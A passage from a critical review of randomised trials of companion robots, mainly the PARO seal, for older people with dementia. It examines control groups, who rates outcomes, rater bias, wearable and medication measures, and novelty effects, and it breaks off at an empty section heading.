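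Both seals reduced neutral expression, but this is hard to score as a benefit because a less neutral face may show pleasure or irritation. Residents with PARO showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5, and more than those with the toy in week 5. A few residents accounted for most of this anger. When the researchers reviewed the videos, they found that these residents were angry because PARO had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept touching it, or the assistant had taken it away, rather than angry with the seal itself. Moyle and colleagues still list anger as a possible adverse effect.

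They conclude that PARO was better than usual care for mood and for agitation observed on video, but better than a plush toy only at encouraging engagement. PARO also gave more pleasure than the toy in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the fifth. They suggest that a home with limited money can use a soft toy, and that a home with a PARO should bring it out when staff are busy elsewhere, not use it to replace them.

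### What the difference costs, and who gains from it

In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation*, Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018) used data from the same trial to calculate that PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the toy $37.26 more. The extra cost for each point that agitation fell on the CMAI-SF, relative to usual care, was $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the toy. They concluded that the toy was slightly better value and that both were much cheaper per point than group activities or sensory therapies.

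These ratios look more precise than they are. Dividing each cost by its cost per point gives a benefit of 3.88 points for PARO and 2.90 for the toy. Those are the differences from usual care in average change among the residents with CMAI-SF scores, which fell by 2.66 with PARO and 1.68 with the toy and rose by 1.22 in usual care. Neither difference was statistically significant. If PARO's true effect were one point, each point would cost about $50, and if it had no effect, there would be no cost per point to calculate. PARO costs $13.21 more per resident than the toy and, at best estimate, lowers the CMAI-SF score by a further 0.98 of a point. The cost figures support only the narrower claim that the toy is cheaper than PARO, and nobody has shown that the two differ in their effect on agitation.

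An average can also hide a large benefit to some residents. Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, looked for such residents among the 138 in the PARO homes. Their strongest finding was that residents who were more agitated at the start were also more agitated at week 10 (*R* = 0.82). Residents who were less agitated at the start engaged more with the seal, and those with milder cognitive impairment showed more pleasure, but these associations were weak. They conclude that people with severe agitation respond poorly to PARO and recommend reserving it for those with low to moderate agitation.

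The recommendation does not follow from the main finding. People who are very agitated at the start of a trial tend to be very agitated at the end, whatever they are given, so the two scores would be correlated in the usual-care homes too. To find out whether severe agitation reduces PARO's effect, researchers would have to check whether the gap between PARO and usual care is smaller for severely agitated residents than for the rest. The trial had the comparison groups to do this, but the analysis used only the PARO homes. Following the recommendation might mean withholding PARO from the people with the most room to improve.

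### Bingo, books and a drink with a visitor

Several smaller trials compared PARO with other activities. In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) randomised 40 residents of a care home in Auckland to an hour with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks, or to the home's normal activities, which Lu and colleagues list as crafts, films and bingo. Loneliness fell significantly in the PARO group compared with the activities group. Since the activities group also had company and something to do, this is better evidence for PARO than the same result against usual care would be.

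The evidence is still thin, because only 17 people in each group were left to analyse. The trial's register entry is titled *Can the companion robot Paro improve quality of life* (ANZCTR), but Lu and colleagues report no main effect on quality of life. The researchers registered the trial retrospectively, so we can't tell from the entry which outcome they had meant to rely on. Loneliness may well have improved, but it was one of three outcomes they asked the residents about, along with depression and quality of life.

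A pilot study for the big Australian trial compared PARO with a reading group. In *Exploring the effect of companion robots on emotional expression in older adults* (2013), Moyle, Cooke and colleagues gave 18 residents with mid- to late-stage dementia both activities in random order. This crossover design compares each resident's responses to the two activities, so differences between people matter less and a small study can detect more. According to Lu and colleagues, the sessions lasted 45 minutes and took place three afternoons a week for five weeks. PARO had a moderate to large positive influence on quality of life compared with reading, and residents showed more pleasure. However, the review *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* notes that the pilot's text describes a large amount of missing data, while its tables give results for all 18 residents.

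Reading may also have been a poor match for these residents. Someone in the later stages of dementia can find it hard to follow a story, and if the reading group left her bored or confused, PARO would look better by comparison without helping her much. The usual worry about active controls is the opposite, that they make a treatment's benefit look too small.

A Dutch trial shows how much the alternative matters. *Dog-handler team visitations for nursing home residents with dementia* (Schuurmans, 2024) describes weekly group sessions with a dog and its handler, with a toy-shop robot kitten and a helper, or with helpers alone, who chatted over a drink. The last group was included to show the effect of human company without an animal. In the largest home, all but one of that group's ten members quit after one session because they found it too boring. They preferred the home's music, crafts and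 sport. In a smaller home, members of the same kind of group looked forward to the weekly gathering.

*Social interaction during dog and robot group sessions* (2021), a paper from the same study, reports that among people who stayed in the trial, those in the robot groups interacted more with the kitten than with the helper, while those in the dog groups divided their attention about equally between dog and handler. The helpers had made similar efforts to start conversations in all groups. But too few people remained for a proper comparison between groups, so the researchers compared each group with a score of zero. A person can easily score above zero just because a helper is sitting beside them, so this test doesn't show whether the kitten added anything to the helper's company.

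### Dogs

PARO is supposed to substitute for a living animal, so several researchers have compared the two. The Auckland home already had a resident dog. Robinson and colleagues observed how people behaved during general activities, with and without the dog, and during PARO sessions. Both the dog and PARO livened up the social atmosphere, but residents touched and talked to PARO more, and more of them joined in conversations about it.

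The comparison was not randomised. PARO was the focus of its sessions, whereas the dog was in the room while people did something else. The residents also already knew the dog, but PARO was new to them. To compare them fairly, the researchers would have had to give a visiting dog the same hour, the same introduction and the same group of people.

Banks and colleagues at Saint Louis University came closer to that in 2008. According to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008), some nursing-home residents were visited by a live dog, others by Sony's robotic dog AIBO, and a third group by neither. After seven weeks, both visited groups felt less lonely than the third and more attached to their visitor, and the researchers found no statistical difference between the robot and the dog. ABC News' *Study: Dogs, robots cheer elderly* (2008) presented this as showing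 that the two were "about equally effective".

Failing to find a difference between the robot and the living dog is much weaker evidence than showing that they are equal. With about a dozen residents in each group, the confidence interval for the difference stretches roughly 0.8 standard deviations in each direction, so the living dog could have been much better without the trial detecting it. To show that a robot is as good as a dog, researchers need to decide in advance how much worse it can be and still count as good enough, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger shortfall. If they allow a shortfall of 0.25 standard deviations, they need about 250 people in each group, by the same arithmetic as before. The trial provides firmer evidence that a visit with either the living dog or the robot was better than no visit, but it can't show whether the benefit came from the dog or from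 the visit itself.

In *Therapeutic effects of dog visits in nursing homes for the elderly*, Thodberg, Sørensen and colleagues randomised 100 residents of four Danish nursing homes to visits with a dog, a PARO robot seal or a soft toy cat. A person brought the animal or toy twice a week for six weeks. Residents touched, looked at and talked to the dog and the seal more than the cat, which agrees with the Australian result on engagement, in another country and with a different toy. Lu and colleagues report no main effects on depression or cognition by the sixth week. Because every resident had a visitor, the trial cannot show whether the visits themselves did any good.

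### A robot inside a therapist's session

Other trials test whether adding a robot improves sessions that a therapist already runs. *Social robots in advanced dementia* (Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues, 2015) reports such a trial at an Alzheimer's centre in Madrid. The researchers rolled a die to assign living units in the centre's nursing home to therapy with or without a robot. The same therapist followed the same plan at the same time of day, for 30 to 40 minutes twice a week over three months. The robots wore vests with pockets and Velcro that held the flash cards and combs for the exercises. In 2012 the researchers compared conventional therapy (38 residents) with PARO (33) and the humanoid NAO (30). In 2013 they compared conventional therapy (32) with PARO (42) and two trained Labradors (36), each dog taking part in half of the sessions.

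In the first year, apathy fell in both robot groups relative to conventional therapy. On the centre's own apathy scale, the average fell from 48.4 to 44.7 with PARO and from 45.1 to 41.5 with NAO, while it rose from 43.2 to 44.4 in the conventional therapy group. PARO and NAO did not differ significantly. But the NAO group had more delusions and lower scores on a standard memory test, and the PARO group became more irritable. In the second year, the effect on apathy did not reappear. Quality of life got slightly worse with PARO and improved with conventional therapy.

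The researchers made around a hundred comparisons without correcting for their number, so about five would have come out significant by chance. Of the ten significant differences between a robot and conventional therapy, four favoured the robot, all on apathy, and six favoured the therapy. Valentí Soler and colleagues call the changes in neuropsychiatric symptoms "a random assortment" that was "minimal at best". That seems right, because a robot with flash cards adds little to a half-hour session in which a therapist is already engaging the resident.

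The researchers also ran NAO sessions at the day centre, which had too few people for a comparison group. Total NPI scores fell from 33.7 to 22.5 among 20 participants, a highly significant improvement. In the nursing home, which had a comparison group, NAO produced no significant difference in total scores. The people at the day centre were younger, and NAO may suit them better. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the 11-point drop NAO caused.

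### Whether a disabled seal is too strict a control

Some of PARO's defenders could fairly object that the toy is not a true placebo, although the register entry for the Australian trial labels its control group "placebo". A placebo is supposed to contain nothing that works, but a furry seal with large eyes is not inert. Valentí Soler and colleagues point out that researchers were already studying animal-shaped toys as therapy for severe dementia before they turned to robots. Weight, softness and a face are part of PARO's design, and comparing PARO with its own body subtracts their effects from the result. On this view, the Australian trial compared two treatments, and PARO could do no better than the toy and still benefit its users.

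The objection is a sound reply to anyone who concludes that PARO does nothing. It does not explain the disappointing results on agitation, because PARO did not beat usual care on the CMAI-SF either. PARO did beat usual care on the videos, but that does not show that the robotics helped. Abbott and colleagues report that a small crossover study of a robotic cat and a plush toy also found no significant difference in agitation. Their pooled estimate for PARO did show a benefit, but it came from comparisons with standard care.

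A manager who can buy either a robot or a stuffed animal needs to know what she gets for the extra money, not whether the robot is better than nothing. She can learn this only from trials that include the toy. Anyone who wants to know whether responsive machines are good company needs the same comparison, including researchers who test companion chatbots. If a silent seal comforts people as well as a responsive one, the comfort is real, but it is not evidence that artificial intelligence benefits them.

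I would side with the buyer for most purposes, but she may not be able to buy the toy used in the Australian trial. It was a PARO without its electronics, and an ordinary soft toy might do worse. The right comparison also depends on what the home offers now. If residents spend the afternoon in front of a television and the home will buy either a PARO or nothing, the PARO should be compared with usual care. A trial with three groups serves both kinds of buyer but has to recruit many more people.

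Researchers can also test parts of a robot's behavior separately. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025), a registered trial in long-term care, uses the companion robot LOVOT. One group gets an active LOVOT that approaches people and starts interactions, a second gets a quiet LOVOT that sits still and responds only to touch, and a third gets no robot. Sessions take place five days a week for a month. Finding no difference between the two robots would mean that taking the initiative adds little, but it would leave open whether responding to touch helps.

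The comparison the Sparrows asked for, between a robot and a shorter visit from a human carer, is harder to find. The Dutch helpers with their drinks come closest, but they were there to isolate the effect of a person, and nobody matched their hours to the price of a robot. In the Australian trial, residents with PARO were alone with it for most of the 15 minutes, and residents in usual care had no extra visitor. That is a realistic test for a home that would use the seal only while staff are busy, but the trial has no group that shows what residents would lose if a home bought seals instead of hiring another carer.

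## Who does the rating

In 2018, 43 people with dementia and chronic pain took part in a trial of PARO in three Australian care homes, and the result depended on who scored their pain. Pu, Moyle and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Using PARO for People Living With Dementia*, randomly assigned 21 of them to half an hour alone with the robotic seal every weekday for six weeks, and 22 to usual care. Researchers judged the residents' pain from their behaviour before and after each session. By these scores, the PARO group had 0.51 points less pain (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.77). Care staff rated the same residents at the start and end of the six weeks. Their ratings of pain, agitation, anxiety and depression did not differ significantly between the groups.

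The researchers' scale, the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia, runs from 0 to 10 and covers breathing, moaning, facial expression, body tension and response to comforting, so half a point is a small change. PARO may have eased the pain for an hour, with the relief gone by evening and nothing left for the staff to notice. The researchers may also have seen the improvement they hoped for, since they brought PARO themselves and the trial's register entry, ANZCTR's *The effect of a social robot on pain* (2018), lists no blinding. Or the relief may have been real and lasting, and the staff were too busy to see it.

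The residents' own reports of pain might have helped to decide between these explanations. The register entry lists these reports, marked on a drawing of a thermometer, as part of the primary outcome alongside the researchers' scores. The published paper's abstract lists only the researchers' scores as primary and gives no result for the residents' reports.

### What the resident can tell

Only the resident knows how she feels, and many people with milder dementia can still describe it. For *How people with dementia perceive a therapeutic robot called PARO*, Pu, Moyle and Jones interviewed participants in the pain trial who had mild to moderate dementia. The participants described better moods and sometimes less pain, though their responses to the robot seal fluctuated. They were the residents best able to explain themselves, so their experience may not hold for the rest. They also knew the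 interviewer was interested in PARO, so politeness may have made their answers more favorable.

Researchers can't hide a robot from the resident holding it. They come closest to blinding residents by giving the control group a disabled robotic seal, because a resident who has never seen the working version has no reason to think she got the lesser treatment.

To assess residents' lives as a whole, several PARO trials used the Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale (QoL-AD). An interviewer goes through 13 topics, including health, mood, memory, family and money, and the resident rates each one poor, fair, good or excellent. Each rating scores 1 to 4 points, so totals run from 13 to 52. A carer can fill in the same form about the resident. People with dementia usually rate their own lives a few points higher than their carers do, and the gap tends to be wider when the carer is depressed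 or worn out.

It isn't obvious whose answer is better. Some residents do not recognise what they have lost, and others have adjusted to it. Some carers imagine how they themselves would feel in the resident's place, or see her life through their own tiredness. The scale's developers offer a combined score that counts the resident's answer twice:

*Q* = (2*R* + *C*) / 3

where *R* is the resident's total and *C* the carer's. Suppose a resident scores her life at 36 and her carer scores it at 30, so that *Q* is 34. A robot seal then gives the carer some quiet afternoons, and she raises her rating to 36. *Q* rises to 36 as well, although the resident's own answer has not changed. A trial that reports only the combined score would credit the robot with improving the resident's quality of life.

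Residents' and staff ratings are worth reporting separately, as they were in the Auckland trial of PARO. Lu and colleagues list no main effect on either in that trial, though it was too small to rule out a modest one.

### Nurses and relatives

A nurse knows how a resident was last month and how she behaves at breakfast, which a visiting researcher does not. A relative can compare her with the person she used to be. This knowledge is the main reason for using proxy reports, but nurses and relatives are themselves affected by the behaviour they rate.

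In the Japanese group-home trial that compared one session with PARO a week with three, each carer used the NPI-Q to rate both the resident's symptoms and their own burden. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* reports an estimated reduction in burden of 3.29 points with three sessions (confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). The estimated reduction in symptom severity was 1.98 points (confidence interval from a reduction of 4.10 to an increase of 0.15). The researchers call the change in severity clinically meaningful and attribute its lack of significance to the small sample of 85. But the change is smaller than the roughly 3 points that Mao estimated as the smallest change that matters, and a larger sample might equally have produced a smaller estimate. A carer who has had three free hours in the week may also judge the same symptoms more leniently.

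An unblinded nurse who likes the robot can make it look beneficial without being dishonest. Suppose she hesitates between two neighbouring frequencies for five of the 14 behaviours on the CMAI-SF, and picks the lower one each time because she remembers the resident laughing at the robot seal. The total falls by 5 points. Scores in the large Australian trial had a standard deviation of about 10, so if every nurse in the robot group did the same, the effect size would be about 0.5 even if no resident behaved any differently. Three such choices per resident would give an effect of about 0.3, which is close to the pooled benefit for agitation that Abbott and colleagues found. The pooled benefit may still be real, but slightly lenient ratings could produce one of that size. A nurse who resented the trial could hide a real benefit by picking the higher frequencies.

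A busy nurse with no opinion about the robot is more likely to miss an effect. Two weeks contain 42 eight-hour shifts, of which a full-time nurse works about ten. For the other 32 she relies on handover notes, on colleagues and on whatever incident she remembers best. Her errors run in both directions, so they don't shift the average of a large group, but they scatter the scores more widely, and effect sizes divide by the scatter. If *r* is the agreement between two ratings of people who have not changed, the expected effect size is

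observed *g* = true *g* × √*r*

If the ratings have a reliability (*r*) of 0.5, a true effect of 0.50 shrinks to 0.35, and the trial needs 128 people in each group instead of 64 to detect it. If the nurse copies her previous answers, no effect will appear, however large the trial is.

Care staff in the same Australian trial were enthusiastic about PARO in interviews, but the groups did not differ on the CMAI-SF, which care staff also completed. Moyle, Bramble and colleagues (2018), in *Care staff perceptions of a social robot called Paro*, interviewed 20 staff from nine of the homes. The staff grew more excited about PARO as the trial went on and less keen on the disabled seal. They thought PARO could improve residents' quality of life, but worried that its price would keep homes from using it.

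One explanation is that the form left out what the staff had noticed. A list of agitated behaviours has no place to record that a woman smiled, or that two residents who never spoke had a conversation about a seal. Abbott and colleagues found the same mismatch across their review and suggest that future trials measure comfort, pleasure, appreciation and communication. That is sensible, but the same enthusiastic staff would still be the wrong people to fill in a better scale. One interview study in the review drew on three recreational therapists in a 125-bed home, who had run the PARO sessions themselves for four months and kept journals about them. People in that position know a lot about how residents respond to the seal, but they are poorly placed to judge what would have happened without it. This was harder still for the Australian staff, because each home received only one kind of seal.

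Trials of other robots show a similar pattern. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* (Hardy, Fanaki and Savoie, 2024) summarises a Danish study in which the robot LOVOT entertained and calmed 42 residents and got them talking, without any clinically significant change in well-being. In an Irish home, ten residents enjoyed a robot called MARIO and interacted more with other people, but their quality-of-life scores did not change. Neither study shows that the scores were right, and a trial of ten people is too small to detect most changes.

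Blinding staff is hard because they can see the robot seal. The Australian researchers kept the homes' allocation secret until the sessions began, so only the first rating was blinded. The Madrid trial of robots in therapy sessions used an outside assessor who did not know which treatment each resident received. But an outside assessor has not spent the past month with the resident, so for a scale such as the NPI she has to interview a carer, and she may simply record that carer's unblinded opinion.

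### Scoring from film

Researchers can use film instead of relying on memory, so that others can check the record. Coders follow a manual that defines each behaviour, such as what counts as looking at the seal. They mark when the behaviour starts and stops in the film, which gives the share of time it occupied. A second coder independently scores some of the same films.

Simple agreement between coders can flatter them when a behaviour is rare, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

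κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Kappa is (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), where *A* is the proportion of moments on which the coders agree and *E* is the proportion on which they would agree by luck. Suppose each coder marks a resident as agitated in 10% of moments. By luck alone they would agree on 82% of moments (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, less than halfway from luck to perfect agreement. Coders also score expressions rather than feelings, and advanced dementia can leave a person's face blank while she is enjoying herself.

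Observers sometimes score emotion live instead. According to the pain trial's register entry, a student researcher watches residents with PARO for ten minutes every Wednesday and scores pleasure, anger, anxiety or fear, sadness and alertness. Live scoring is cheaper, but nobody can check the scores later.

Coders can see whether a resident is holding a robotic seal, even if they work in another building and know nothing about the residents. Moyle, Jones and colleagues describe the Australian trial's response to this problem in *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns*. Research assistants who collected or coded data worked with only one group, and in separate places. This kept coders from comparing the PARO films with the others, but a coder who scored only PARO films still knew the seal was there. It also made differences between coders hard to separate from differences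 between treatments, because a strict coder would make one group look more agitated. The trial reduced this second problem by subtracting the score for the 15 minutes before each session, since a strict coder would be strict about both halves of the film. To properly blind the coders who score agitation, researchers could film every group at a time of day when no seal was in the room.

Filming at other times would also help with the method's main limit, which is how little time it covers. Three 15-minute sessions are less than 0.5% of a week, so the Australian films can't show whether a resident's evening was any easier, and their results could differ from the CMAI-SF scores without either being wrong.

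Some purposes call for ratings over a short period. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, gave hospital patients with dementia or delirium two one-hour visits, with PARO for 45 patients and with a research assistant for 42. They scored agitation and pain at the start and then every 20 minutes. A frightened patient may only need to get through the next hour, and ratings every 20 minutes suit that much better than a form about the past fortnight.

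Software can take over part of the observer's job. In a later trial of PARO for pain, registered with ANZCTR, a research assistant films a resident's face for three seconds with a tablet before and after each session, and an app called PainChek helps to score the pain. The assistant may hope that PARO will work. That hope can't directly affect the app's part of the scoring, but it could affect which three seconds the assistant chooses to film.

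### Armbands

A wearable device can record a resident's activity day and night, including when no coder is watching. The Australian researchers fitted residents with an armband that estimated steps, physical activity and sleep for 24 hours at a time, before the trial and in weeks 5, 10 and 15. They assumed that movement partly reflected agitation and predicted that PARO would reduce it.

Many residents would not keep the armband on. Moyle and colleagues required at least 10 hours of wear in each 12-hour period, and only 175 of the 415 residents (42%) wore it long enough during the day and 280 (67%) at night. Some took the armband off and lost it, and small women found it hard to wear. The most restless residents seem the most likely to pull it off, though the researchers found that the residents they included resembled those they left out. When later readings were missing, the researchers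 used the last one they had.

The table gives the averages before the trial and in week 10.

| Measure | PARO | Disabled seal | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daytime steps | 323 → 156 | 149 → 160 | 386 → 487 |
| Daytime physical activity (hours) | 2.18 → 1.59 | 1.38 → 1.40 | 2.10 → 1.83 |
| Night-time steps | 71 → 28 | 45 → 67 | 65 → 58 |
| Night-time sleep (hours) | 7.05 → 6.53 | 6.66 → 6.59 | 7.07 → 7.13 |

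Daytime steps decreased significantly more with PARO than with usual care, by 269 steps (confidence interval 37 to 501). That is a few minutes' walking, and 101 of those steps come from an increase in the usual-care group. Night-time steps and daytime activity also decreased significantly more with PARO than with the disabled seal. But the PARO group started with 2.18 hours of activity and the disabled-seal group with 1.38, and the PARO group was still more active in week 10. A group that starts high partly by chance tends to move back towards the average, and the analysis counts that change as an effect of treatment. Step counts are especially unstable because most residents hardly walked. The standard deviation in the PARO group at the start was 950, three times the average, so a few residents who walked a lot could change the result substantially.

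Of the 30 comparisons for week 10, three were significant, none of them for sleep. Chance alone would produce one or two. Moyle and colleagues write that the PARO group improved most on every average score, but their figures show PARO residents sleeping half an hour less at night than before, while the other groups' sleep barely changed. They conclude more cautiously that PARO may have some effect on movement and none on sleep, but even this slightly overstates the evidence from the step counts.

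Even a clear fall in steps would be hard to interpret. A resident might take fewer steps because he has stopped pacing the corridor in distress or because he no longer walks to the dining room. Nobody recorded what the residents were doing, so the armband data can't distinguish the two cases. Moyle and colleagues acknowledge that more movement usually benefits health, but say it can also harm people with dementia, as wandering sometimes does.

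The pain trial used the same armband. In *The effect of a social robot intervention on sleep and motor activity*, Pu, Moyle and colleagues (2021) described care-home residents as largely inactive and expected less pain to lead to better movement. Opposite changes in activity would therefore have counted as success in two trials that shared a lead researcher. In the pain trial, movement did not differ between the groups. On the last day of sessions, residents with PARO had gained 1.9 hours of daytime wakefulness and lost 1.35 hours of daytime sleep relative to usual care. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, and the differences were no longer significant the day after the sessions ended.

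Only seven residents in that trial wore the armband for long enough on all four occasions. More than half used a walker, had other trouble moving or could not leave their beds, and the armband cannot count steps taken with a walker. Pu and colleagues argue that the lack of blinding should matter little for an objective measure. That is true of the device itself, but a care worker decides whether to put the armband back on after a bath, and a carer who knows that a PARO session is coming may wake a resident for it.

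The Norwegian trial of group sessions that found a delayed fall in agitation also had a better result for sleep, reported later in *Effects on sleep from group activity with a robotic seal* (Jøranson, Olsen and colleagues, 2020). Residents wore a movement sensor on the wrist for seven days before and seven days after the 12 weeks of sessions. Compared with usual care, the PARO group slept longer, woke less often and spent more of their time in bed asleep. If nights varied independently, averaging seven would cut the random variation in a person's score by a factor of about 2.6 relative to a single night. The sessions differed too. Nurses led them in groups in Norway, while the Australian residents were alone with the seal. Jøranson and colleagues credit social stimulation through the group activity, but their trial had no group that met without a seal for comparison.

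### Fewer pills

Medication use is an attractive outcome measure because homes already record it, residents do not have to wear or remember anything, and a pharmacist who knows nothing about the robot can do the counting. The results vary across trials. Psychotropic drug use fell among Norwegian residents with severe dementia, while Moyle and colleagues report no significant change in medication over time or between groups in the Australian trial. In the pain trial, residents with PARO used fewer as-needed medicines, with an estimated difference of 1.2 (confidence interval 0.1 to 2.2), but their regular prescriptions did not differ.

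Even if the pharmacist is blinded, people who know about the robot decide how many pills residents get. A doctor may cut a sedative because the resident is calmer, or because a home that has just bought a robot is trying to use fewer drugs. Antipsychotics raise the risk of stroke and death in people with dementia, so a fall in their use is a benefit as long as distress does not rise. But a cut in painkillers may be a loss for someone who already gets too little relief. Pu and colleagues point out that more than half of care-home residents have clinically relevant pain despite the growing use of pain medicines.

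As-needed painkillers are a particularly ambiguous measure because a resident gets one only if she asks or a nurse notices that she is in pain. A resident absorbed in the seal may get fewer because she hurts less, or because she asks less or looks so contented that the nurse passes by. In the pain trial, the staff ratings had seemed to contradict the researchers' scores. But if staff rated pain about the same in both groups while giving the PARO group fewer pills, PARO may have kept those residents equally comfortable on less medicine. With 43 residents, though, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out that staff missed a good deal of pain. Nurses in such a trial could give as-needed painkillers whenever a resident's pain score passes a set threshold, so that their opinion of the seal has less influence on the number of pills given.

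## Novelty, lasting effects and taking the robot away

Few of the trials described so far lasted longer than three months, but a care home that buys a robot seal may keep it for years. Some of a resident's pleasure in the first weeks may be a novelty effect, a response to something because it is new, which fades with familiarity. A trial that ends before this effect fades will make the robot's lasting benefit look larger than it is. The large Australian trial may show some of this fading, since PARO gave residents significantly more pleasure than the disabled seal only at the start.

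### Use, liking and well-being

"Wearing off" can mean that people use the robot less, that they like it less, or that it no longer does them any good. These changes need not happen together. One person may chat to a robot every morning out of habit long after it has begun to bore her, while another may be fond of a robot he seldom switches on. Either may become lonelier for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as a daughter moving away.

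Suppose researchers recruit 200 older people who live alone and give half of them a talking robot for a year. They record how long people use it, ask them to rate it from 1 to 5, and measure loneliness in both groups on a scale from 20 to 80, where higher scores mean more loneliness. The figures in the table are invented.

| Week | Use per day (minutes) | Rating of the robot | Loneliness, robot group | Loneliness, comparison group |
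| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no robot yet | no robot yet | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 60 | 4.5 | 42 | 46 |
| 10 | 35 | 3.4 | 41 | 45 |
| 26 | 15 | 3.6 | 45 | 45 |
| 52 | 12 | 4.2 | 46 | 45 |

In a 10-week trial, the robot group would end up 4 points less lonely than the comparison group, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points if the standard deviation is 10. The researchers would conclude that the robot works, though they might worry that people were tiring of it. Researchers who measured only at the start and end of a 12-month trial would find that people liked the robot but that it had no effect on their loneliness. Both findings would be correct for the time they were measured. Using people's ratings of the robot to judge its benefit would give the wrong answer in both trials, because the ratings fall while loneliness is improving and recover after the improvement has gone.

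### Months in people's homes

The dip and recovery in the invented ratings follow a real study, *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016). The researchers placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Users' opinion of the robot fell at first and later rose. The researchers link the rise to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar. A study that stopped during the dip would have shown only the novelty wearing off.

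De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017) studied Karotz, a 30 cm internet-connected rabbit with moving ears that read out news, weather reports and reminders, in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*. They interviewed 21 participants from different types of household, so their findings may not hold for care-home residents with dementia. They held 97 interviews, compared with the 126 that six per participant would have made. Some participants had stopped using the rabbit before the end.

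Average ratings can rise when unhappy users drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. If six users rate a robot 4 and four rate it 2, the average is 3.2. If the four unhappy users then drop out, the average becomes 4.0. Some of the recovery in the 70 homes may have happened this way. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), the same researchers studied people who refused or abandoned the robot and concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over, but useful to keep them.

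Logs record how much people use a robot, but not why. *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) combined usage logs with interviews of older adults who hosted a robot at home for between one and twelve months. Whether people used the robot depended partly on guilt, as well as on its persona, its movement, its habit of starting interactions and whether it met their expectations. Interviews can distinguish a guilty user from a contented one, which logs can't, but the researchers held them a month into each stay, so they don't cover the last eleven months for people who kept the robot for a year.

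A robot can also raise its usage figures by speaking first. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* (Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Osaka in which people living alone were still using a small talking robot called RoBoHoN after several weeks. The robot greeted them at 7 a.m., said good night at 10 p.m., and sang or moved at random during the day to draw them into conversation. That may be good design for someone who is lonely, but replying to a greeting is weaker evidence of interest than starting a conversation.

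The longest of these studies also used RoBoHoN. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed five women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment or a psychosis that began late in life. All five kept using the robot in daily life, and they continued to rate it as fairly easy to use. The table gives their loneliness scores on the UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80.

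| Participant | Before | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 13 | Month 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51 | 43 | 39 | 45 | 48 |
| 2 | 39 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 35 |
| 3 | 45 | 29 | 30 | 22 | 33 |
| 4 | 47 | 42 | 46 | 43 | 45 |
| 5 | 34 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 26 |
| Average | 43.2 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 37.4 |

All five women in the study by Nagata and colleagues were less lonely at month 18 than before the robot came, and on average they kept most of their early improvement. Participants 1 and 4 lost most of theirs, while participants 3 and 5 kept most of theirs. These results fit poorly with the researchers' statement that the early improvement did not last, which they consider consistent with a novelty effect. They also cite a study of Hyodol, a talking doll, in which depressive symptoms had improved at three months but not at six.

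This doesn't show that the robot cured anyone's loneliness, because there was no comparison group, and Participant 5 also began to attend day care more often and had more family visits. The starting scores are also a problem, because each woman had already had the robot for two to five months, and the researchers had taken it away for two months before installing it for the long study. If losing the robot had made the women lonelier, their starting scores were unusually high, and some of the later fall was recovery from losing it.

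Two of the women also show that liking the robot and improved well-being don't always go together. Participant 4 wanted to keep the robot and was so attached to it that she kept a cooling pack beside it after it remarked on the heat, but her loneliness hardly changed. Participant 5 scored 8 points less lonely at the end, but she turned down the chance to keep the robot because its conversation was repetitive.

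### A claim of no novelty effect

This problem takes a different form in care homes, because staff decide when to bring a robot out. Bradwell (2022) reports in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* that the Joy for All cat and dog showed no novelty effect over eight months in eight homes in Cornwall. Four homes received the animals in January 2020 and the other four about four months later. Staff completed the scales before the trial and at month 4, when symptoms had improved more in the homes with robots. They did not complete the scales again because of the pandemic, and they also stopped filling in the wall calendars on which they had recorded how residents used the animals.

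The claim of no novelty effect therefore rests mainly on telephone interviews with care staff at month 8. The interviewers asked whether the animals' use, or residents' reactions to them, had changed over time. The researchers coded nine passages from the answers as "no novelty", which is not a count of homes or residents. In half of the homes, staff had had the animals for only about four months.

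The interviews are reasonable evidence that staff still found the animals useful and that some residents had adopted one as their own. They are much weaker evidence about residents' well-being, since nobody measured symptoms after month 4. Bradwell acknowledges that staff may have had trouble remembering how the animals had affected each resident over several months. During the pandemic, residents also lost their visitors and outings, which may have kept them interested in the animals for longer. Homes that had shared an animal among a group now tended to reserve it for particular people.

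The calendars could have shown whether use was falling before the interviews, but they covered only about a quarter of the days in the first four months. Staff recorded 516 hours with the animals in that time, averaging 3.9 hours per interaction. Repeating the symptom scale at month 8 in the homes that had the animals first would have been a better test, but it would also have needed a comparison group, and by then every home had robots.

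### Taking the robot away on purpose

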